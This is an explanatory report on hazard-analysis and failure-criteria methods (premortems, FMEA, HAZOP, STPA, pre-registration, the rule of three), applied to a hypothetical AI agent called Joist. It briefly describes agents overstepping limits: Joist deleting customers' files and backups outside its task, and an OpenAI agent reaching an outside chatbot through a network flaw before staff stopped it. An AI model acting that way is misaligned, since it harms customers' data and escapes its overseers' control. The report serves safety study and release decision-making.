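Imagining an event can make people think it is more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the research to a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and his colleagues. Participants read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as contribute to the Peace Corps or commit suicide. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they considered it more likely. Later researchers found the same effect with elections, sports and people's expectations of their own success.

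Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even if people don't explain it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine a victory for either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Students who also explained the victory did not differ from those who only imagined it. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. This changed their predictions about whether the team would reach a major bowl game, but not their predictions of its win-loss record.

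Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) offers a reason why explaining an event can make it seem more likely. To explain an event, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. In doing so, they look for evidence that fits, interpret unclear evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. Some of this bias remains when they later judge how likely the event is.

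Klein has participants make this same assumption by telling them that the project *has* failed. The loss of confidence in the premortem trials could therefore come partly from imagining failure, regardless of how good the participants' reasons were. An experimenter could test this by giving some teams a sound plan and others a flawed one. If confidence fell equally in both groups, the exercise would be lowering confidence without helping people tell sound plans from flawed ones.

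For builders, though, some extra pessimism may be useful. Larkfield's staff have spent months explaining to investors, customers and each other how Joist will succeed, and the same effect should have made success seem likelier to them. A premortem makes failure seem likelier. The two distortions might roughly cancel out, but they may not be the same size.

If the committee imagines only one failure, it may overrate that failure and overlook others. Hirt and Markman found that people gave less biased judgements after explaining two possible outcomes instead of one. The second outcome had to seem plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining it led people to think of further possibilities themselves. A scenario in which Joist seizes control of the power grid would probably do little to weaken the committee's belief in a smooth launch, but one in which it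 fills a customer's disk might weaken it.

Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) found much less bias from explanations. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* reports their two experiments, which had pre-registered hypotheses and involved 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four published studies without the results, with the results, or with the results and an explanation. The explanations did not reliably make people more confident that repeating the study would give the same result. But before making this judgement, everyone also had to explain how the study could have turned out differently, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias. The experiments are also only an indirect test of imagined events, because they used real findings with ready-made explanations.

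### When reasons are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing many reasons against a belief can help less than listing a few. Students in the study read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. The students then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

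The experiments studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more predictable than it was. In the second, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the outcome was if they hadn't been told who won.

| What students did | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned who won, listed two alternatives | 54% |
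| Learned who won, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to list ten alternatives became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely. They managed fewer than nine on average and gave the task a median difficulty rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those who listed two. Sanna and colleagues think that people treat this difficulty as evidence that there can't be many other possible outcomes.

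A premortem leader who demands ten causes of failure from each engineer could produce the same effect. An engineer who gets stuck after six may leave the meeting more confident in Joist than before, even though they learned only that inventing causes is tiring. Asking each person for two or three is safer, and a group can still build a long list that way. The game development teams that Roose and colleagues studied built long lists from fewer than three different reasons per person.

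This evidence is limited because no condition in either experiment had more than 21 people, and the students judged a past event rather than a forecast. The underlying hindsight effect also has a mixed replication record. The replication database of FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study from which Sanna and colleagues took their war scenario. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* reports that one attempt with 890 people succeeded, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two later attempts failed. A related 1977 study asked people to judge the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one attempt to repeat it, which succeeded with 608 people and a smaller effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Neither entry covers the difference between two reasons and ten.

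### What a list leaves out

In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with branches such as the ignition system, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". Participants, including car mechanics, estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version with several major branches removed.

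People who saw a shortened tree should have assigned the failures from the removed branches to "all other problems". Suppose people who see the full tree attribute 40 failures to three branches and 8 to "all other problems". Without those three branches, "all other problems" should receive 48. In the experiment, people who saw a shortened tree assigned far too few failures to that branch, almost as if the missing causes did not exist.

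*Fault Trees* also reports that people considered a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches. If Larkfield's security team adds five items about hackers to the list and the file deletions get one line, hackers will look like the bigger danger, even if all five items describe the same attack.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people overlook problems missing from a fault tree mainly because those problems do not come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a problem belonged to made this worse. The experiment did not support another explanation, that people trust the tree's designers to have included everything important. A note at the bottom of a risk form saying that the list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much.

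Klein's procedure has an advantage here because people write down their own reasons before they see anyone else's. A lab loses that advantage if it asks staff to fill in a template of standard risks. Even without a template, the next person to read the finished list faces the same problem as someone reading a fault tree. A product manager who reviews the list alone can easily treat it as complete, although every item came from people who had worked on the same product and run the same tests.

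### Assigned critics and real ones

Organisations that worry about too much agreement sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the majority. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, compared such critics with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant favoured a low payment to an injured person and exchanged arguments with others who were secretly following a script. In some groups, one of the scripted members argued for a high payment. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases, so only participants' beliefs about their source could make a difference.

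With a devil's advocate, participants mainly thought of further support for the view they already held. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. Real dissent did better than three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one who privately disagreed with the assigned position, and one who agreed with it. Even a critic who agreed with the position was less useful when the group knew the role had been assigned.

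In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that people cannot have a real argument with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate won't change their mind after a good reply or get annoyed by a bad one. The group may also feel it has dealt with the objections simply because somebody voiced them.

Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. This is consistent with Nemeth's work, which compared assigned critics with real ones. The form of the criticism may matter too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate,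 who attacks the plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates the plan against a rival based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to finish.

In a premortem, nobody can tell real doubts from objections that colleagues invented for the exercise. This protects the doubters, but Nemeth's results suggest that it also has a drawback, since an engineer who is seriously worried about overnight sessions may sound like someone playing along. An assigned dissent report, which OpenAI has also tried, could have the same problem. Larkfield could reduce it by asking people afterward which of the listed failures they actually expect. It could also invite the two staff members who reported the deleted files to the meeting, since their dissent is real.

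## Tests of engineers' methods for finding failures in advance

A premortem relies on whatever comes to mind when people imagine a disaster. Engineers have more systematic methods, in which a team divides a system into parts or steps and asks the same questions about each one. This ought to reduce the problem that Fischhoff and colleagues found with fault trees, where people barely noticed that whole branches were missing. It also leads to two testable predictions. Two competent teams studying the same system should produce similar lists of failures, and those lists should include most of the accidents that happen.

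### How FMEA works

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest of these methods. Aerospace and car companies use it widely, and hospitals began to adopt it in the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps:

1. Choose a process, usually a risky one.
2. Assemble a team from several disciplines.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart and list how each step could fail, why, and with what effect.
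4. Score each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".
5. Recommend changes that remove the failures or reduce the risk.

Teams often choose a cut-off and treat only failures above it as high-risk. This is the usual practice in radiation therapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 48 of which used FMEA.

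*A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) recommends 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first FMEA on a narrow topic, spread over four to six sessions one or two weeks apart. Even four weekly sessions would take up the three weeks Larkfield has before its launch and leave no time to fix anything.

If Larkfield did find the time, its flowchart of an overnight job might include a step in which Joist frees up disk space and another in which it rents extra servers. The team could score one failure from each step like this:

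| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joist deletes a customer's database and its backups | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Joist leaves rented servers running all night | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |

With a cut-off of 70, Larkfield would deal with the servers and leave the databases at risk.

Multiplying the scores causes this problem because they are ordinal, meaning that they only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but multiplying treats it as exactly twice as bad, which nobody has established. Suppose that a night of unused servers costs $10,000 and happens once in 5,000 jobs, while a lost database costs $10 million and happens once in 100,000 jobs. Leaving detection aside, the servers cost an average of $2 per job and the databases $100, so the failure ranked second is 50 times as expensive as the one ranked first.

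Very different failures can also get the same number. Shebl and colleagues point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible, and that 24 different combinations of scores produce a 60. One of these combinations is a severity of 1, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 10, which describes a harmless fault that nobody notices. Larkfield's table would give it the same rank as the lost database.

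A small disagreement about one score can also change a failure's number a lot. Suppose one failure has scores of 3, 8 and 8 and another has scores of 8, 3 and 8, with severity listed first. Both products are 192, but adding one point to severity raises the first by 64 and the second by only 24.

Shebl and colleagues think teams can do without the scores, since most of the benefit comes from people in different jobs discussing the process. They also worry that a team with a numerical target will work on lowering the scores instead of protecting patients. Larkfield could keep the scores and still avoid the worst mistake by first reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

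### HAZOP and its guide words

For about 60 years, the chemical industry has relied on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team looks for departures from what the designer intended. According to the University of Idaho's *HAZOP*, the team selects a component, notes its intended function and picks a property such as flow or temperature. It then combines that property with a guide word, such as "no", to form a possible deviation, such as "no flow". The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and checks whether existing safeguards are good enough.

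The same words work on software. Suppose Larkfield intends Joist to delete temporary files from a job's own folder when the disk is nearly full:

| Guide word | Meaning | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention happens | Joist deletes nothing and the job crashes |
| More | Too much of it happens | It deletes temporary files that another program still needs |
| As well as | Something else happens too | It also deletes the backups |
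| Part of | Only some of it happens | It deletes half of a linked set of files |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | It makes extra copies and fills the disk |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | It deletes another customer's files |

Someone who had never heard about the two incidents at Larkfield could identify the deletion of backups as a possible failure by working through this table. But the words only prompt people to think. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that teams are likely to miss important deviations if they pick them by rote from a standard set.

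### STPA and unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because she thinks the older methods focus too much on parts that break. In many modern accidents, every part does what its designers intended. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the pipes that carried waste gas to a flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Software causes many accidents of this kind by following its instructions in situations where they are dangerous.

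STPA has four steps. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. Third, it asks how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways: nobody gives the command, someone gives it when it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe command.

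At Larkfield, the engineer on night duty can send Joist the command "stop this job". The engineer might never send it, or might send it while Joist is moving a database, which would leave the data split between two servers. They might also send it an hour after the files have gone, or let the job restart before anyone knows what went wrong. The team would then ask why the engineer might be late, and could discover that Joist's alerts go to a chat channel that nobody reads at night. An FMEA could easily miss this, since neither the alert nor the channel is broken. A late command was also the problem at OpenAI, where staff took hours to stop the agent that had reached an outside chatbot.

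### Whether two teams find the same failures

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited one team from each of two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. The teams, with 14 members in total, carried out separate failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They agreed on the main steps of the process, but only 17 of the 50 possible failures each team listed appeared on both lists, so each missed about two-thirds of what the other had found. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have fixed different problems first.

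Real differences between the two hospitals could explain some of the disagreement, but they cannot explain it in a later comparison within a single service, which monitored patients on the blood thinner warfarin. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) gave two groups the same diagram of the service's work. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other spent two hours on a quicker method in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step.

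The FMEA group found 72 risks and the "what if" group found 61. More than half of the risks on each list had no counterpart on the other. The FMEA group put 12 risks that needed further action in its most serious category, and the "what if" group fully identified none of these and partly identified five. The groups used different methods and had different amounts of time, which must explain some of the difference between the lists, but the same facilitators ran both sessions on the same day, which should have made the lists more alike. Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate that about 190 risks might exist in total.

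Nine of the ten participants said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards to patients, but the two groups disagreed so much about which hazards were serious that some of the nine must have been wrong. A release committee that holds a single workshop could be falsely reassured in the same way, because without a second group's list it could not see how much it had missed.

Even members of the same team disagree about scores. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Ashley and Armitage, 2010), individuals gave the same failures widely different scores, and the order of priority depended on how the team combined them. Ashley and Armitage prefer scores that a team agrees on through discussion, because members then have to explain their reasons to each other. Scores are even harder to compare between teams. In *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects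 analysis*, separate groups analysed radiation treatment for different parts of the body, and the paper warns against comparing their risk priority numbers directly. So if one lab's worst failure scores 200 and another's scores 400, an outsider cannot conclude that the first lab's model is safer.

### Comparing the lists with real incidents

Two different lists could both be useful if each contained the failures that matter most. To check this, researchers have compared lists with incident reports, accident records and the experience of starting up a new plant. The share of problems that the methods found varies a lot:

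| Study | What the researchers compared the analysis with | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 reported incidents with two antibiotics | 59% |
| Suokas and Pyy | Causes of 69 incidents, mostly at Finnish process plants | 55% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Hazards known after the start-up of a distillation unit | About 90% |

In the hospital study, the two FMEA teams together listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22 incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common problem in the hospitals' own database. The test was fairly easy, because the incidents had occurred before the teams met and anyone could have looked them up. Shebl and colleagues therefore recommend that teams consult incident reports and audits as well as their own experience. Larkfield's committee should read the two reports of deleted files before it draws any flowcharts.

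The teams' scores did not match the database either. They expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who had reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. The teams may have been more accurate, since hospital staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, the reporting system contained about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records.

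Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, took the causes of industrial accidents and near misses and judged whether any of four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified them. They concluded that the methods would have found 66% of the physical causes, 49% of the human ones and 33% of those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misunderstandings of what the plant was doing were especially hard to find. Nobody carried out the analyses, so these figures depend on the judgement of people who already knew what had gone wrong. Hindsight may have made some causes look easier to find than they were.

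*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a more direct test at Grindsted Products, a Danish chemical company. A team of designers, safety staff and risk analysts studied a new unit for separating methanol from another product. They did a HAZOP, examined possible operator errors in 15 steps, and went through a checklist of the causes of about 2,000 past accidents. They then recorded further problems that appeared while the company tested and started the finished plant.

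The team found nearly all of the roughly 200 significant hazards that were visible on the drawings. Testing revealed about 20 more that the drawings did not show, such as a drain that would have splashed the operator with hot water. Taylor and colleagues therefore estimated that the desk work had found about 90% of the hazards. About 90% of the hazards it identified still looked significant once the plant was built, so there were few false alarms.

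These results are much better than the other two, partly because the team combined several methods and worked in unusual detail. The timing also helped, because Taylor and colleagues assumed that all the hazards had come to light by the end of start-up. However, they called their report interim and said that only several years of operation would show how safe the plant was. Any hazard that appeared later would lower the 90%.

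In the last days of testing at Grindsted, someone noticed that a single fault in the control system could open a valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had recorded the general problem during the design, but its action sheet was ambiguous, and the dangerous valve remained despite some related safety improvements. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse each solution again after adopting it. If Larkfield decides that Joist must ask before deleting anything, it should apply the guide words to that new step too, starting with "no answer".

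### What the diagram leaves out

Most of the hazards that teams missed were outside their description of the system. In Potts's study, earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the warfarin service and others, such as their family doctors. Both workshops almost entirely overlooked these risks because the system diagram covered only work that the service controlled. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise, and left it off the final list.

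The HAZOP at Grindsted had a similar gap. The team did it before anyone had written the operating procedures, so it missed problems that arose only when an operator forgot a step or left a valve open. The later study of operator errors led to 23 changes to the plant.

Better prompts can fill some of these gaps. The Grindsted team had earlier done a HAZOP of another design with similar distillation equipment. For the second HAZOP, it added a printed list of possible causes. The number of disturbances it found on the matching equipment rose from 9 to 19, and the number of resulting changes rose from 2 to 12. The team had more practice by then, so the list may not explain the whole increase. Taylor and colleagues thought the list helped mainly towards the end of long meetings, when people were running out of ideas and patience.

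The obvious diagram for Larkfield would show Joist and the customer's files and cloud servers. It could easily omit the people at Larkfield who answer alerts, the other companies whose systems hold copies of the files, and the customer's employee who is asleep. The team could usefully start by asking why it drew the boundary where it did.

### STPA against the older methods

Leveson admits that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP. In many of the published comparisons, the HAZOP team knew its method well and the STPA team did not, or the system was very simple. She considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the best so far. It examined a fertiliser plant that had had a hydrogen fire. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the relevant part of the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but had missed a cause of the fire. A valve that supplied gas to a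 seal needed to close when another unit shut down, but the design did not provide for this.

The researchers then gave the design information from before the plant opened to an STPA team that did not know about the fire. This team identified the causes of the fire and the right corrective actions. It also found gaps in the automatic controls and mistaken assumptions about what operators would do, which the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. The STPA team had less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team, and knew less about the plant.

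It is impressive that the team found the fault without knowing about the fire, but the comparison was not entirely fair. HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire when the researchers did the STPA, so on that point STPA could only equal or beat it. To find out which method misses less, researchers would need to choose plants without knowing what either analysis had found, apply both methods and wait for incidents. Leveson also does not report how many of the STPA team's recommendations were unnecessary. Flagging more possibilities will catch more real faults but also take up more of the engineers' time.

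According to Mylius, two Google engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to one of the company's software services and found defects in it. Google concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This shows that a small team can get useful results from STPA, though the engineers might also have found the defects with another method in the same time.

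### The premortems at Savannah River

Staff at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina used premortems and more structured reviews on the same projects. EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, collected the results of 39 premortems from a period of almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks in total, with between 11 and 60 in each premortem. A premortem took about three hours on average, including the time spent agreeing on a response to each risk.

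Later in each project, teams used guide lists and standard risk topics to review activities such as design, construction and testing one by one. The projects' official risk registers ended up with 425 risks, of which 313 (74%) came from the premortems and 112 from the guided reviews.

EFCOG concludes that premortems identify risks far more efficiently than other techniques. The premortems were quick, but they always came first, so they were credited with every obvious risk. If the guided reviews had come first, they might have identified most of the risks in the register. The teams rated the 112 risks found later as serious about as often as those from the premortems, so a project that stopped after its premortem would have missed serious risks.

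The 74% also doesn't measure accuracy, because it compares one list of risks with a longer list that many of the same people wrote. EFCOG did not report which of the 425 risks came true, or which problems hit the projects without ever appearing on a register. Suppose a project has a register of 20 risks, 15 of them from a premortem, and later suffers five serious problems. The premortem's share is 75% whether all five problems were on the register or none were. A record of the problems as they occurred would have made the same 39 premortems a test of how well the method predicts failures.

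### Applying the methods to AI

Few AI companies seem to have used these methods routinely before the recent growth of frontier models. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who built complex systems, advised companies on them or taught the subject. The interviewees reported that formal hazard analysis was mainly for regulated industries such as aerospace. One had tried to introduce a new method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too slow for the team's schedule. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because a written record could make them appear culpable later. Another company gave employees a bonus if a failure they had reported in advance happened.

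Mylius found that frontier labs' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. To show an alternative, Mylius applied STPA to a proposed set of safeguards for an AI agent that does research inside a lab, and concluded that STPA can reveal causes of harm that unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible, given what happened at the fertiliser plant. However, the analysis followed up only one of 18 hazards, and no second team analysed the same system without STPA, so there is no way to tell what STPA added. Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work. This would make the analysis cheaper, but the lab would have to check that a model does not leave out hazards that it might cause itself.

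Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) have adapted failure-mode analysis to people who work with AI. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, they go through each point where a person and a machine exchange information. They check, for example, whether the machine gives the same answer twice and whether a small change in its input alters its output a lot. In their invented example, an AI system suggests landing sequences to an air traffic controller who has no time to understand them. The controller may start to ignore the system or accept its suggestions blindly. Larkfield's customers could react to Joist's requests for confirmation in either way. Larwood and colleagues have only illustrated their method, so nobody yet knows whether it finds more failures than an ordinary discussion.

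All of these methods depend on assumptions that fit a chemical plant better than a frontier model. FMEA assumes that a team can divide the system into parts and examine each one. Some of the people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed said this was difficult with machine learning, and nobody can identify the part of Joist that decides which files to delete. Larkfield can divide a job into steps instead, but Joist plans its own steps and may choose different ones next time.

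HAZOP requires a clear statement of what each part should do. Larkfield can write one for freeing up disk space, but not for every job that 2,000 customers might invent. The analysis also goes out of date quickly. Shebl and colleagues recommend updating a hospital's FMEA regularly because treatments and technology change. A lab may replace its model every few months. One person Martelaro and colleagues spoke to said that the team has to start again as soon as it finishes a review.

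Probabilistic risk assessment has the most demanding requirements, because it tries to calculate how likely an accident is. The analyst estimates how often each part fails and combines the rates along every chain of events that leads to harm. Suppose Joist deletes the wrong database in one job out of 1,000, and one backup in 100 turns out to be unusable. If the two failures are independent, a customer loses everything in one job out of 100,000. But if Joist can reach the backups, the same mistake may lead it to delete them too. In the worst case, the customer loses everything in one job out of 1,000, which is 100 times as often.

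The failure rates are hard to get. A manufacturer can test thousands of identical valves, but Joist's failure rate depends on the task, the customer's instructions and the model version, and it rises if someone is trying to misuse Joist. Taylor and colleagues described a similar difficulty in 1982, writing that they urgently needed failure rates for chemical plant parts, and needed methods for analysing control software even more urgently. A calculation also leaves out every chain of events that nobody has thought of. For this reason, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They add that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees a complete list of hazards.

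STPA depends less on these assumptions. It needs no failure rates, and analysts can treat the model as a single part with uncertain behaviour, then concentrate on the people and software meant to control it. Its weak point is the diagram of commands and information. OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot through a network flaw, a route that a diagram of the intended connections would not have shown. STPA could still have helped before the incident, because a team can list "the agent reaches the internet" as a hazard without knowing how it would happen, and then ask who would stop the job and how long that would take.

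## Failure criteria fixed in advance, in science and in AI labs

Hazard analysis gives a release committee a list of possible failures, but it doesn't determine which test results should stop a launch. People who see the results before setting a criterion can usually find a reason to go ahead. Medical researchers and psychologists face the same temptation with their experiments, and since about 2000 many of them have had to write down in advance what will count as success. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether fixing a criterion early makes a difference.

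### What happened when scientists had to commit

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the data could therefore report success for most useless drugs. If they must name one outcome beforehand, the chance of a false success falls to 5%.

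Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, 2015). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The American trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers then had to record their main outcome there before they had results.

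Twelve of the 25 later trials did find a benefit on another heart-related outcome. Without registration, some of those teams might have presented that outcome as the main one. This makes registration a plausible cause of the drop, but other things changed too. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so new drugs had to improve on better care, and earlier researchers may already have found the most easily discovered treatments. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out two rival explanations. The later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo, and industry funding made no difference to the results.

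Psychologists have a stricter form of pre-registration called the registered report. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan and agrees to publish the study. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

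Researchers choose the format, and they may pick registered reports for ideas they doubt. Many registered reports also repeated earlier studies, although only about half of those that tested new ideas reported support. The format also changes two things at once, by fixing the criterion and guaranteeing publication whatever the result. Even so, 96% is too high to be an honest success rate. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of papers would report support.

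Setting criteria in advance doesn't help if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. In 2015 Ben Goldacre, a doctor at Oxford, and his colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them (*COMPare*, 2019). The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

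None of the three studies randomly assigned research teams to register their plans or not, as a proper test would. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, Scheel and her colleagues compared authors who had chosen different formats, and the COMPare team had no comparison group. The studies also measured what scientists reported, which is only a step towards better decisions. Better reporting would still matter a great deal to an AI lab, because a committee that sees only the flattering results is unlikely to decide well. A lab also has a stronger motive than most scientists to switch criteria, since a failed test may lose it months of sales.

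### What a usable criterion has to specify

The statement "We will not release Joist if it is dangerous" commits Larkfield to nothing, because the committee can decide later what "dangerous" means. A criterion needs six parts to bind the people who wrote it.

1. The test. This covers the tasks, the version of the model, and the tools and permissions it has.
2. The threshold. OpenAI treats a model as High risk in biology if it gives "meaningful" help to novices who want to make a known weapon. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.
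3. The effort made to draw out the capability. A model can fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI's rules call for the most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). ailabwatch wanted a safety buffer as well, meaning an allowance for what better techniques might later draw out. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had one, expressed as a multiple of the computing power used in training.
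4. The consequence, such as a delay, a smaller launch or an extra safeguard.
5. Who may override it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint. The board can reverse the decision.
6. How people record changes. Without dated versions, nobody can tell whether the threshold came before the result.

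Larkfield might write this for overnight jobs:

| Part | Larkfield's criterion |
|---|---|
| Test | 3,000 overnight jobs, drawn at random from requests by trial customers and run on copies of their systems, with the version and permissions planned for launch |
| Threshold | Joist deletes one or more files outside the job's folder without an instruction to do so |
| Effort | Two engineers from another team also spend a week designing 200 jobs meant to provoke deletions, with full disks and vague instructions. The same threshold applies |
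| Consequence | Joist launches without overnight jobs until the team has fixed the cause and passed the whole test again with new jobs |
| Override | Only the chief executive, in writing, with reasons sent to the board before launch |
| Changes | The company's lawyer keeps a dated copy. After any change, Larkfield reports the results against both the old and the new wording |

Joist could easily fail this test. If staff ran about 3,000 overnight sessions in their six weeks, the two deletions they reported suggest a rate of about 0.07%. At that rate, Joist would have about an 86% chance of deleting at least one file in 3,000 jobs. A criterion that the team already knows it will meet, such as another 1,000 one-hour tasks, would only give false assurance.

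### The rule of three

The number 3,000 comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that extends the calculation for Joist's 1,000 test tasks to any number of trials *n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. No failures in 3,000 trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. If Joist's true failure rate were higher than 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of 3,000-trial test series would have no failures.

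The committee can use the rule in reverse by choosing a tolerable rate and working out how many tests it needs. Suppose each of the 2,000 customers runs one overnight job a day:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Deletions this would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |
| 180,000 | 0.0017% | 1 a month |

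Two deletions a day would probably ruin the product, and Larkfield can't run 180,000 overnight jobs in three weeks. Clean tests can show that Joist isn't terrible, but the committee needs something else to make the remaining risk tolerable, such as backups that Joist has no permission to touch.

One deletion in 3,000 jobs raises the upper bound on the deletion rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. An engineer might argue that the job was unusual and should not count. If the committee agrees, it gets the lower figure by departing from criteria fixed in advance, as the COMPare team found medical researchers doing.

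The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If Larkfield runs 100 different jobs 30 times each, and Joist nearly always does the same thing on the same job, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 100 would. The bound is then closer to 3%.

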